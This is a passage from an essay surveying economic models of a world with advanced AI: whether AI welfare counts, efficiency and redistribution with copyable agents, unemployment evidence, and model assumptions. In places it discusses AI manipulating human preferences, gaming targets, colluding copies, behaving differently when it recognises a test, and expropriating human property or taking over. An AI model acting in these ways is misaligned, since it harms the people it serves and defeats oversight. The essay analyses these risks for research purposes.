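where L is the amount of AI labour in use, *s* is the share of it that people can verify, and τ measures how closely AI follows human intentions. With 100 units of AI labour, 60 per cent of it verifiable and τ at one half, X is 20. If AI did exactly what people intended, X would be zero. Even on the successor view, a perfectly obedient AI would therefore add nothing to the AI term, however rich its inner life, while a trading program that games its targets would add something. The formula suits the question of whether resources that escape human control are wasted. An economist who wanted to include AI welfare in general would need a term for every AI system whose own good counts.

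An economy can also move from path A to path B without anyone choosing a value for λ. According to the paper, companies gain from using AI that nobody can check, while much of the risk falls on others. The paper suggests that people who enhanced their own minds might come to share the preferences of AI systems, which would make the choice of λ less important. But it concedes that a predator and a less intelligent species wouldn't have the same goals just because they shared an understanding of physics.

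### Whether anyone is there to benefit

The AI term could also be zero because the AIs are not conscious and so have no utility. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a society with extraordinary technology and wealth but no conscious beings, which he compares to a Disneyland without children. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises how competition could lead there. Artificial minds that have to earn wages may outsource more and more of their thinking until they are hardly separate individuals. If conscious minds are not the most effective way to get work done, the minds that remain may not be conscious.

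Output in such an economy could keep growing, so no growth forecast would reveal the change. On path B, the 20 units would no longer count toward welfare, and only the 4 units that go to humans would. Bostrom's scenario assumes that competitors can gain an advantage by doing without consciousness, and nobody knows whether they can. Perhaps any mind capable enough to run an economy is conscious, or perhaps no mind built from computer chips is.

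Some philosophers would say that a society could have beneficiaries even if none of its members were conscious. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* notes that some accounts of moral status don't require consciousness, and cites work on AI that acts as an agent without being conscious. On such an account, a system could count morally because it has goals.

Small weights can have large effects if there are enough AI systems. A trillion systems, each given one hundredth of a human's weight, would together count for as much as 10 billion people, more than are now alive. The weight is contentious partly because setting it slightly too low would leave out most of the welfare in the world, while setting it slightly too high could justify giving humanity's resources to machines that feel nothing.

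Hanson thinks people are too quick to reject strange descendants, much as foragers criticised farmers and farmers criticised industrial society. He advises anyone tempted to disown the next era to study it first from the point of view of its typical residents, including what they enjoy and take pride in. This is good advice about ems, who would have human memories and habits, but it doesn't help with Bostrom's empty economy, where there may be no point of view to study.

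### Markets and the question of who counts

Under the first welfare theorem, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Perrier's version for economies with AI specifies whose gains and losses count. An economist first assigns every AI system to one of Perrier's four categories, and only those classed as agents or welfare subjects count alongside humans. Each individual's welfare depends on goods, rights and the institutions that govern matters such as liability and manipulation.

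Whether path B is efficient depends on who counts. If only humans count and both paths are possible, path B is inefficient, because moving to path A helps humans and harms nobody who counts. If AI systems count too, the same move harms them, so path B is efficient. Counting AI systems makes it harder to call an outcome inefficient, because more individuals could lose from any change.

Perrier proves that an equilibrium is efficient, for a given list of who counts, under seven conditions:

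| Condition | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| The list of who counts is fixed before trade begins | The same allocation is efficient on one list and wasteful on another |
| Every right that affects welfare has a price, an owner or legal protection | People lose something valuable that no market recorded |
| AI delegates serve the people they act for, or a charge corrects the difference | An AI shopper buys what suits its own objective |
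| Nobody can alter another's beliefs or wants without payment or regulation | A firm profits by changing what its customers want |
| Buyers can check origin, quality, liability and alignment | Honest and fraudulent products sell at the same price |
| Everyone takes prices as given and buys the best they can afford | Powerful sellers restrict supply |
| Welfare changes smoothly, and a little more of something always helps | The comparison of costs in the proof no longer works |

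If one of these conditions fails, the theorem no longer guarantees efficiency, though the market might still reach an efficient outcome. Perrier is careful to make this distinction. One of his examples of a failed condition is an AI shopper that misjudges its owner's tastes, a problem Hadfield and Koh also raise.

For this case, Perrier shows that the owner loses at most twice the largest gap between the AI's valuation of a bundle and its true value to her. If the gap is never more than 5 units, the AI might overrate the bundle it buys by 5 and underrate the best one by 5, so she loses at most 10. When the AI hires another AI to do the shopping, the total gap is the sum of the gaps from each handoff, which may cancel out or accumulate.

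Perrier accepts that economists already know these problems as agency costs, externalities and hidden information, but argues that AGI makes them more common and larger. That seems fair for most of the conditions. The one about who counts is different, because economists have rarely had to defend their choice of who counts. They could take for granted that the consumers in a model were people and the machines weren't.

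### Redistribution among agents that can copy themselves

A popular hope about AI is that society could let the economy grow as fast as possible and then compensate the people who lost out. The theoretical basis for this hope is the second welfare theorem, under which a market can reach any efficient outcome from suitable starting endowments. In a companion paper, Perrier sets out what the theorem's usual proof would need in an economy with superintelligence.

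He gives each individual a weight between 0 and 1, and everyone with a weight above zero counts. The list of who counts has to stay the same while the government works out its transfers and people trade. AI systems that can copy, merge or split themselves make this difficult.

Suppose a government shares out 1,000 units equally among 100 people and 100 AI systems that count as individuals. Each gets 5. If one of the AI systems then makes 800 copies of itself, there are 1,000 recipients and each gets 1. The total paid to humans drops from 500 to 100, although nobody broke a rule or took anybody's property.

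A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* proposed treating an AI and all its copies as one citizen, with a single vote and a single basic income. That would keep each person's payment at 5. But copies diverge as they have different experiences, and one may eventually have as good a claim as anyone to be a separate individual. Other commenters asked who would protect such a copy from the rest of its group, and when it could leave. The answers would determine how much income humans receive as well as how AI systems fare.

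Transfers also can't compensate for some losses. Perrier calls a right non-fungible if no quantity of goods could make its owner indifferent to losing it. A person might feel this way about the right to refuse changes to her own mind. Prices and payments then can't secure that right for her, so the law has to protect it directly.

Transfers can also fail if somebody changes what people want after they receive the money and before they spend it. A government might pay each person exactly what they need for a good diet. If an AI seller then persuades them to buy something else, the payment no longer has the result the government planned. Perrier's conditions therefore rule out such manipulation unless somebody pays for it or regulates it. Changes that come from a person's own learning or from public information don't count as manipulation.

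AI systems' wants may also be unstable. A single system might rank options one way when it negotiates and another way when it cares for a patient, so no single ranking would fit all its choices. Perrier suggests that this could be common in very capable AI, which may work more like a society of smaller agents than like one person. He gives reasons to take this hypothesis seriously but doesn't show that it is true. If it is, somebody has to choose which ranking measures the system's welfare, and the system itself may be able to influence that choice.

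One of the two remaining conditions is a technical one about the shape of the set of possible outcomes. The other is that institutions can tell whether everyone received what the plan specified. All seven conditions are necessary for the standard proof, but another method might reach the same outcome. A government can feed people whether or not the theorem holds, but if it doesn't hold, the government loses the assurance that it can leave efficiency to the market and deal with fairness separately.

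### Wants that somebody else can change

Economists usually take people's wants as given and judge an outcome by how well it satisfies those wants. They know that wants form over time, but for most purposes they can ignore how. This works reasonably well among adults of similar ability, who can usually resist one another's persuasion or at least recover from it.

A five-year-old and her parents are a better comparison for humans among far more capable minds. The child has real wants, but her parents can change most of them. They sometimes use pressure or trickery, but more often they only need to explain a consequence, suggest something she hadn't thought of or take her somewhere new. She knows much less about the world than they do, so she is a poor judge of any bargain they offer. She will probably also pick up their religion and feelings about their country without anyone trying to persuade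 her.

Her wants still matter, and ignoring them would be cruel. But if she says she is happy with her presents, that is only weak evidence that her parents are treating her well, because they had a large part in deciding what she would ask for.

A numerical example shows what goes wrong in the standard measure. Suppose a person has 100 units of income and spends it on evenings out with friends and on an AI entertainment service, both at a price of 1. At first she cares mostly about her friends, and values a bundle at

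(evenings out)^0.8 × (entertainment)^0.2

She buys 80 units of the former and 20 of the latter. The AI then persuades her to care mostly about entertainment, which swaps the two exponents, and she reverses her purchases:

| What she buys | Value by her old tastes | Value by her new tastes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 evenings out, 20 entertainment | 61 | 26 |
| 20 evenings out, 80 entertainment | 26 | 61 |

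Her income and the prices are the same as before. An economist who measured her satisfaction before and after would record 61 both times and conclude that her welfare had not changed. But her welfare has fallen by more than half if judged by her old tastes, and more than doubled if judged by her new ones.

Changing a want can also be cheaper than satisfying it. If a person wants a house that costs 100 units, and an AI can spend 5 units persuading her to prefer a flat that costs 20, the AI has "satisfied" her for a quarter of the price. An AI instructed to satisfy as many human wants as possible would have a reason to do this to everyone. The same concern applies to AI systems themselves. The reading guide to Bostrom's book raises the possibility that people will select for artificial minds that like conditions close to slavery. One might doubt that such a mind's situation was good even if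 all its wants were satisfied.

A change in what people want is not always harmful. Children learn to like vegetables, and adults are often grateful to a teacher who gave them a taste for something difficult. We can't always judge such a change by a person's old tastes, because that would rule out education, or always by their new ones, because that would permit brainwashing.

Behavioural welfare economics offers a middle course between these rules. Its practitioners accept that the same person may choose differently depending on the time of day, the default setting or how the options are presented. One approach is to discard choices made under misleading conditions, and to call an option better only if people prefer it in all the remaining conditions. Perrier cites this field in reply to the objection that welfare economics can treat autonomy as just another thing people want. He argues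 that satisfying a want someone else planted is not equivalent to satisfying one a person formed freely.

This works in many present cases. If people cancel a subscription as soon as the button is easy to find, an economist can reasonably ignore the months in which they failed to find it. But in the example above, if neither set of choices is plainly the product of deceit, the method can't resolve the conflict between the two rankings. It also requires somebody to tell good conditions from bad ones. If an AI understood persuasion far better than any human does, it could manipulate people in ways that no economist would recognise. And if AI systems shaped people's surroundings from birth, there might be no undisturbed choices left to use as a standard.

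Humans could employ AI advisers of their own, a defence that small children lack. But an adviser's usefulness depends on how closely its objective matches its client's welfare, and the client may not be able to tell. Societies protect children with a patchwork of laws that restrict what adults may sell them or do to influence them. Similar laws could protect adults from superior minds, but economists could then no longer start their analysis from free choice between informed people.

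The comparison with childhood is in some ways too optimistic. Most parents love their children, and most children grow up to be their parents' equals. Neither is guaranteed for humans living among superintelligent AI systems.

### What work gives people besides pay

Some measures of welfare, such as death rates and memory tests, don't depend on what people say they want. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) includes both in its review of evidence on people who live without a job. It draws on studies of the unemployed, retired people, lottery winners, financially dependent spouses and citizens of the Gulf states. All four authors work at Google DeepMind.

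They searched several databases, followed citations and favoured studies that come close to showing cause and effect, such as those that follow workers after a factory closes. But they used their own judgement to choose and interpret the studies, and didn't combine the results into overall averages. Their figures therefore come from individual studies or earlier reviews and can't be added up.

Losing a job against one's will is harmful. In a Danish study of plant closures, workers' mortality was 79 per cent higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11 per cent higher 20 years later. If two in a thousand such workers would normally die in a year, a 79 per cent increase means between three and four deaths. Denmark has a generous welfare state, so poverty seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. Unemployment also worsens mental health and lowers life satisfaction by more than the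 loss of income explains.

Yet in some studies, unemployed people's average day-to-day mood is about the same as employed people's. Many people dislike working, and unemployed people have more time for leisure. An economist who measured welfare by mood might therefore see little damage from mass unemployment, while one who measured it by life satisfaction or mortality would see a great deal.

Retirement looks quite different, with more than 90 per cent of American retirees satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people through retirement, about 70 per cent stayed much as they were, 25 per cent got worse and then recovered, and 5 per cent improved. The study included only people who lived for roughly another eight years, which may make the results look too positive. The 20 to 30 per cent of retirees who feel they were forced to stop working tend to do worse, even when researchers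 allow for health and income. Early retirement also weakens memory and other mental abilities, an effect that satisfaction surveys wouldn't detect.

Chan and colleagues conclude that choice explains much of the difference. A study of mothers also suggests that choice matters. Those who stayed at home but wanted a job did worse than all the others, including those who worked mainly for the money and would rather have been at home.

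Social expectations also matter. In a German study, unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and could call themselves retired, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found a 23 per cent fall in depression when people passed the age for early retirement. For these people, a large part of the harm of unemployment seems to have come from being expected to have a job.

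### What a payment can replace

The psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that a job gives people five things besides income: structure for their time, social contact, status, regular activity and shared purpose. Another psychologist, David Fryer, thought the main harm of unemployment was lack of money, which leaves people unable to plan their lives. An Australian study compared the two theories and found support for both. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of how unemployed people felt. Status, time structure and shared purpose also mattered, but social contact and regular activity did not.

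A basic income could relieve the financial strain, and other evidence suggests this would help a great deal. After a plant closure, depression rose almost four times as much among American workers as among European workers. Europeans have stronger safety nets, though they also have different attitudes to work. Within the United States, more generous unemployment benefits reduce the effect of unemployment on suicide risk.

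Chan and colleagues conclude that payments alone would fall well short, because they don't supply status, structure or purpose. Their evidence is stronger for the claim that payments would not be enough than for any estimate of the shortfall. They left out studies of universal basic income because most participants still work or need to, so their judgement about basic income rests on what happened to other groups rather than on trials of the policy.

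Studies of lottery winners offer the closest evidence on how people respond to suddenly receiving a lot of money. Between 85 and 89 per cent of winners in American and Swedish studies kept working. The average prize in the Swedish study was slightly under 400,000 dollars, which yields only about 16,000 a year at a 4 per cent return, so many of those winners probably still needed their wages. The American evidence is stronger because, in one study, the winners who kept working had won 5.2 million dollars on average, or about 208,000 a year at the same return. All of them had jobs they could keep, and some presumably enjoyed their work.

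Other activities can provide some of the benefits of work. Volunteering improves older people's health and sense of purpose, and one or two hours a week seems to provide most of the benefit. Hobbies help too. Looking after grandchildren now and then is good for people, though being their main carer can be a strain. Governments can also create jobs. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men during the Great Depression, lengthened their lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6 per cent.

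### From today's jobless to an automated economy

None of these groups lives in a world where AI can do everything. Each resembles the people in such a world in one respect and differs in others:

| People today | What they would have in common | What would be different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployed | They lost their work against their will | Most people around them still have jobs, and they may find another |
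| Retired | They live for years without work | Most chose to stop, after a career that others respect |
| Lottery winners | They have money they didn't earn by working | They can keep their jobs |
| Dependent spouses | Somebody else pays for what they need | They depend on a partner who may care about them |
| Recipients of basic income | They get regular payments without having to work | Most still work or need to |

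The harm from lost status might fade if nearly everyone stopped working. British evidence shows that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner, household or region is also out of work. But if AI replaced some occupations years before others, the people it displaced would face the same expectations that unemployed people face now. Today's findings therefore apply best to the early, uneven part of the transition. Chan and colleagues say the difference between present and future societies is perhaps the main limitation of their review.

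The encouraging results about volunteering may carry over less well. Volunteers benefit more when they feel that others appreciate them, and today they often do work that would otherwise not get done. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, describes a condition he calls post-instrumentality, in which human effort is no longer needed for anything practical. A volunteer in a food bank would then know that a machine could do her job better. Some activities would keep their point. A friend's visit, for example, is valuable partly because it comes from a friend. But nobody has studied a population in which all useful work was optional in this way, so we don't know whether an hour or two a week would still be enough.

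Dependence is a further problem, and it can stay hidden while things go well. After a divorce late in life, women's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and men's by 21 per cent, largely because many of the women had given up paid work to raise children. Whole populations can be dependent in a similar way. Before the oil price crashed in 2014, Gulf governments offered citizens secure, well-paid public jobs with light workloads, and public-sector workers in Arab countries reported being happier than private-sector workers. When money ran short and governments cut subsidies on necessities, people protested, and the authorities often responded with repression. A wellbeing survey before the crash would have recorded the citizens' contentment, but not how little say they had over whether the arrangement continued.

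## What a model that predicted human welfare would have to contain

An economic model can overlook people's dependence too, if the economist assumes that today's arrangements will last. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks most economic work on the world after AGI has this fault.

In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit (2026) describes an economic model as a projection of a very complicated world onto about ten numbers and a few differential equations. Choosing what to keep is harder than solving the equations, and an economist with different intuitions could usually have found other equations that gave a different result. Correct mathematics is therefore little evidence that a forecast is right. Kulveit makes this criticism of both Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which predicts small gains from AI, and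 Trammell and Patel's essay, which predicts that machines will take over all work.

### Ten assumptions at 60 per cent

Kulveit calls a consideration crucial if it can flip the result. Suppose an analysis settles ten crucial questions by assumption, and each assumption has an independent 60 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 per cent.

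That multiplication is valid only if the assumptions are independent, and they probably aren't. Suppose there is an even chance that AI stays under firm human control. If it does, each assumption (that AI systems own nothing, that courts protect property, that human tastes stay stable and so on) has a 95 per cent chance of holding. If it doesn't, each has a 25 per cent chance. Each assumption still has a 60 per cent chance overall, but all ten hold together about 30 per cent of the time, which is fifty times Kulveit's figure.

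Dependence between assumptions can also make it less likely that they all hold. Kulveit notes that economists sometimes combine assumptions that undermine each other, such as that anyone can copy AI cheaply and that comparative advantage protects human wages. Even with only three assumptions, each 60 per cent likely, the chance that all three hold together could be zero.

The 0.6 per cent is also the probability that the analysis is sound, and an unsound analysis can still reach a true conclusion. If each failed assumption has a one in four chance of overturning the conclusion, the conclusion has a 35 per cent chance of surviving. Suppose instead that the forecast is a yes or a no, and each failure flips it. Two failures then cancel out, and with ten such questions the forecast is right almost exactly half the time, which is no better than a coin toss.

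So I wouldn't put weight on the number itself, which Kulveit offers only as an illustration.

 The question of which assumptions are crucial matters more, and the answer depends on what an economist is trying to predict.

### Forecasts that survive

One reader objected to Kulveit that forecasts of explosive growth or a falling labour share seem to hold even if AI systems become consumers and reshape what people want. The objection is largely right about growth. In Hanson's model, the economy grows at 45 per cent a year whatever happens to the human population.

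In *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, makes the case with even simpler tools. He defines AGI as AI that can do every task a human can, including physical tasks through robots. He starts with 100 million AI workers and doubles their number every year. If labour's share of income is two thirds, doubling all labour multiplies output by 2^(2/3), an increase of 59 per cent, even without new capital or better technology.

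Output could grow quickly even if, as a common objection holds, firms take decades to adopt anything new. Cunningham supposes that potential output doubles every year while actual output closes only 3.5 per cent of the gap each year, a pace at which a fixed gap would take 20 years to halve. Actual output still more than doubles within five years. In the long run it settles at about one twenty-first of potential output, a level that potential output reached a little over four years earlier.

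Cunningham adds that even if people kept paying extra for services from humans, the output of everything else would keep doubling. An assumption can therefore be crucial for predicting human incomes but barely matter for predicting growth.

Growth forecasts face some of these problems too. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas asks who would buy the extra output if automation destroyed most wages. Firms that expected weak demand might stop investing, and the economy could shrink. Korinek answers that machines can be customers too, but this works only if the machines' owners want to spend or invest their earnings. Cunningham accepts that limited land, energy and minerals must eventually slow growth. A growth forecast may therefore depend on two or three of the ten questions, while a forecast of human welfare depends on nearly all of them.

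### Whether the tools are at fault

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks training in economics can make people worse at reasoning about AGI. His post *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* starts from two principles with a good historical record. The first is that labour keeps its value as the number of workers grows, because people find new productive things to do, though wages may dip at first. The second is that a product gets cheaper as demand for it grows, because manufacturers gain experience, though its price may rise at first. AGI is both a worker and a product. If the first principle keeps its work valuable and the second keeps lowering its cost, building more of it is always profitable, and Byrnes concludes that the market never reaches an equilibrium.

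A reply to Byrnes's post points out that supply and demand still determine a price at every moment, and that the price rises or falls depending on which shifts more. The post and the reply can both be right, because a market can clear every day while the number of AI systems explodes. In Korinek's framework, this explosion ends when land or energy runs short.

Byrnes has three other complaints. The words "labour" and "capital" encourage economists to treat AGI as equipment, like an injection-moulding machine, and to overlook any goals it might have. GDP may barely change even when life changes beyond recognition, for instance if a new technology is very cheap and regulation keeps everything else expensive. And textbooks teach that both sides gain from trade, although killing people and taking their property is sometimes more profitable. These complaints are about economists' habits more than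 their methods, which can represent theft, as Thompson's models do using ordinary game theory.

Some standard economic tools fit AI fairly well. Principal-agent theory describes what happens when a principal delegates work to an agent whose aims may differ. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies this theory and the law of agency to AI systems that already navigate the internet and carry out tasks with little supervision.

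*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* by Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examines the limits of this theory. Economists use "agency rents" to measure what a principal loses to a badly aligned agent. Carlier and Davidson found that the models rarely include an agent more intelligent than its principal, that small changes in the set-up alter the results, and that rents cover only part of what people fear from AI. One reader replied that the conclusions of any theory depend on its assumptions. This dependence is a bigger problem here because nobody has been able to check a model of delegation against an agent that outperforms its principal at everything, whereas astronomers can check a theory of gravity against the planets.

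In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé (2022) called existential risk from AI science fiction. Designers build AI to maximise expected utility, a tool it shares with economics. This approach works in "small worlds" where somebody can list the outcomes and their probabilities, and Naudé argued that an AI confined to such worlds poses little threat. Kolt describes agents that work on the open internet, which weakens the premise that AI is confined to small worlds. Naudé still wanted economists to study existential risk, partly so that others wouldn't discredit the subject.

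The best defence of standard economics is its record. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson recalls arguing with Yudkowsky about whether a small, obscure AI could suddenly improve itself and take over the world. He answered that this contradicts a huge literature on growth, which shows that most innovations have been small and have come from many industries and places, and that most of the world has gained from even the biggest ones. He allows one exception: humans mostly displaced the pre-human species, because those species couldn't share innovations well. People worry that superintelligent AI could displace humans in the same way. The literature on growth describes humans, who can all learn to use a new invention, so we can't use it to predict whether humans could keep up with innovations made by superintelligent AI.

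### Seven additions

Kulveit ends with questions for economists, including whether AI systems in their models are agents, whether they own capital, how they consume, and what kind of government the modelled economy would need. Anyone building a model to predict human welfare would have to answer these questions and several more.

Human ownership would have to change over time within the model. A simple law of motion for human wealth W is

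W′ = W + return on W + wages + transfers − consumption − losses

where losses include theft, seizure and bad bargains. If human wealth would otherwise grow by 3 per cent a year, annual losses of 1 per cent leave people 2.7 times as rich after 50 years. Annual losses of 5 per cent leave them with little more than a third of what they had. National accounts, tax records and household surveys give the starting value of W and today's rates of saving. The starting value would remain useful, but past losses are a poor guide, because people have never done business with owners far more capable than themselves.

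The model would also have to explain why anyone respects property. Kulveit observes that a property right is often just a row in a database, backed by a state's monopoly on violence, its ability to monitor people and its willingness to act. An economist could make the chance that a violation is punished depend on the strength and incentives of each side, as Thompson does in a simple form. Colonial and totalitarian governments provide many historical cases of expropriation, and researchers can test how often people catch today's AI agents breaking rules. Neither is a good guide to superintelligent AI, because past rulers needed other people to work and fight for them, and inspectors who can catch a weak AI may fail completely with a strong one.

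AI goals need an explicit weight on humans, and the shape of the AI's utility function matters as much as the weight. Suppose an AI chooses the share *x* of all resources that humans get, and maximises

w · u(x) + (1 − w) · u(1 − x)

where *w* is the weight on humans. If *u* is logarithmic, humans get exactly the share *w*. If *u* is linear, they get nothing unless *w* is at least one half. With a weight of one in a million and an economy a million times as large as today's, the first AI would give people as much as the whole world now produces, and the second would give them nothing.

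Evidence about these goals is thin. Language models sometimes choose like textbook economic agents, but this may be because their training data include economics textbooks, as Hadfield and Koh point out. It also matters which humans' welfare an AI gives weight to. *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Korinek, 2026) distinguishes an AI's alignment with its operator from its alignment with society. A recommendation system that maximises engagement may do what its operator wants and still polarise the public. Tests of current systems can reveal such conflicts, but a more capable AI might have other goals, or behave differently when it recognises a test.

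An economist also has to decide how many AI agents there are. Suppose ten copies of one AI sell a product that costs nothing to make, at a price of 100 minus the total quantity sold. The price is 50 if the copies act as a single seller, and about 9 if each chooses its own quantity in competition with the rest. Researchers can count chips and running copies, and can test whether copies collude by running experiments with groups of AI agents. The supply of chips would still limit a superintelligence, at least for a while, but observations of how today's copies behave are less useful because later systems could merge, split or coordinate in new ways.

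The model should represent human needs as physical quantities, such as food, land, clean water and a tolerable temperature. Income can't stand in for them if their prices may rise without limit. In his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek says that for most of history land was the bottleneck and humans were disposable, and he warns that AI could make humans disposable again by making labour reproducible. The evidence here is the best of the seven, because nutrition science, agronomy and climate science already provide good figures, and human bodies would need much the same under superintelligence. But conditions might move outside the range that people have so far had to survive. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would use a thousand times as much after a decade, and nearly all of that energy would end up as heat.

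The model also needs a law of motion for preferences that AI can alter, so that next year's tastes depend on what people see and hear this year. Economists normally infer preferences from choices, but in a lecture, Andrew Leigh lists choices among the signals that AI makes less reliable, along with prices and credentials (Australian Treasury, 2026). Kulveit suggests borrowing from existing economic models of how parents shape their children's preferences. Studies of advertising and persuasion could supply starting values. These would probably be lower limits for a superintelligence, which should be at least as persuasive as any human.

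Finally, the economist has to state a rule for whose welfare counts. Surveys can establish what people believe about this, and research on consciousness might change their minds, but neither can settle what the rule should be. The economist can make the choice visible by reporting human survival, human consumption and AI consumption separately, then combining them under several such rules. The rule could stay the same for a superintelligent economy, but applying it would be harder, because someone would have to find out which of the new systems had any welfare.

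### Broad and narrow models

Kulveit sees two sound ways to respond to so many open questions. One is to broaden the analysis and use probabilities throughout. If property depends on government, the modeller studies government, and if government depends on violence, the modeller studies military technology. Kulveit considers this necessary for anyone who wants to make forecasts or recommend policies.

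The drawback of making all seven additions is the number of possible combinations. If each addition has only three plausible settings, there are 2,187 combinations, and the results could range from universal wealth to extinction. A broad model can still show which settings affect the results most, and therefore what evidence would be worth collecting. But economists have little incentive to build one. An economist who works on AI told Kulveit that referees dislike unfamiliar set-ups and that small changes to established models are much easier to publish.

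The other response is to model one part of the problem and state clearly where the model stops applying. Kulveit mainly objects when authors or readers treat this kind of work as a complete forecast. The mathematics holds under its assumptions, but the summaries and social media posts leave those assumptions out and reach many more people.

### Tool World and Agent World

A report for the research organisation RAND is a good example of a narrow model with marked limits. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compares two extreme futures up to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps human workers and researchers. Output is

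Y = K^0.35 · (A · H)^0.65

with capital K, technology A and human workers H. In Agent World, AI can replace people and multiply, so output becomes

Y = K^0.35 · (A · (H + ω · M))^0.65

where M is the number of AI agents and ω is the number of human workers that each can replace, between 1 and 10. M grows with investment in computing hardware. AI agents also do research, each with the output of 1 to 20 human researchers, and this raises A. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs:

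| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Average size of the economy in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

On average, the Agent World economy ends up about 3.6 times as large as the Tool World economy, but a few runs with very high growth pull up the average. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy is only about 1.7 times as large. In 2 per cent of runs, Tool World grows faster, because the AI agents are few and not very productive.

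Sytsma grades every input by the quality of the evidence for it. Capital's share of income and population growth are well established. The number of AI agents that a unit of computing power can support is "highly speculative", and the highest value in its range is 1,000 times the lowest. The date when AI agents can start to replicate themselves is "pure speculation". The number of agents per unit of computing power best explains the difference between the two worlds, followed by the share of output that society invests in computing. The growth advantage therefore depends mostly on inputs with little or no evidence behind them.

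Human welfare is not among the model's outputs. Sytsma uses total GDP as the main measure of welfare and treats most of the seven additions as settled or leaves them out:

| What a prediction of human welfare needs | Sytsma's model |
| --- | --- |
| Human ownership over time | Left out |
| Reasons to respect property | Left out |
| AI goals | AI is safe and works for human ends |
| Number and boundaries of AI agents | A number that grows with computing hardware, with no boundaries |
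| Physical human needs | Left out, and the workforce follows US population projections |
| Preferences that AI can alter | Left out |
| Whose welfare counts | Total output, whoever receives it |

The workforce is the same in both worlds, so humans cannot die out in Agent World. Sytsma cites an estimate that AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts of power by 2030, nearly four times the 2022 level, but the model has no explicit limit on energy. He also acknowledges that his assumption about welfare would be a problem if AI agents had interests of their own or if the returns from their work went mainly to them.

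The share of income that goes to AI systems could determine which world leaves humans richer. Suppose that humans receive all income in Tool World, but that AI systems keep part of it in Agent World. At the median growth rates, humans would need about 60 per cent of Agent World's output in 2045 to be as rich as in Tool World. If they received half, they would be poorer than in Tool World, even though Agent World had grown more than twice as fast.

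Sytsma weighs growth against safety. He calculates that Tool World would be the better choice through 2045 if its safety and other unmodelled benefits were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the GDP of 2025, depending on how much the decision-maker dislikes risk. He also values bringing the start of self-replication forward by a year at about 60 per cent of a year's GDP. The second figure could sound like a reason to hurry if quoted alone, but it depends on the assumptions that AI is already safe and that the gains are worth the same whoever gets them. Sytsma says it isn't a policy recommendation.

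This model takes the share of output that goes into computing hardware as an input, but that share depends on who owns the output. Human owners might spend most of their income on houses and holidays, while AI owners might put nearly all of theirs into more hardware. A fall in the human share could then speed up growth, which would lower the human share further. To add human ownership to the model, an economist would have to solve for growth and ownership together rather than divide up the output at the end, and the result would depend on what the AI owners wanted.
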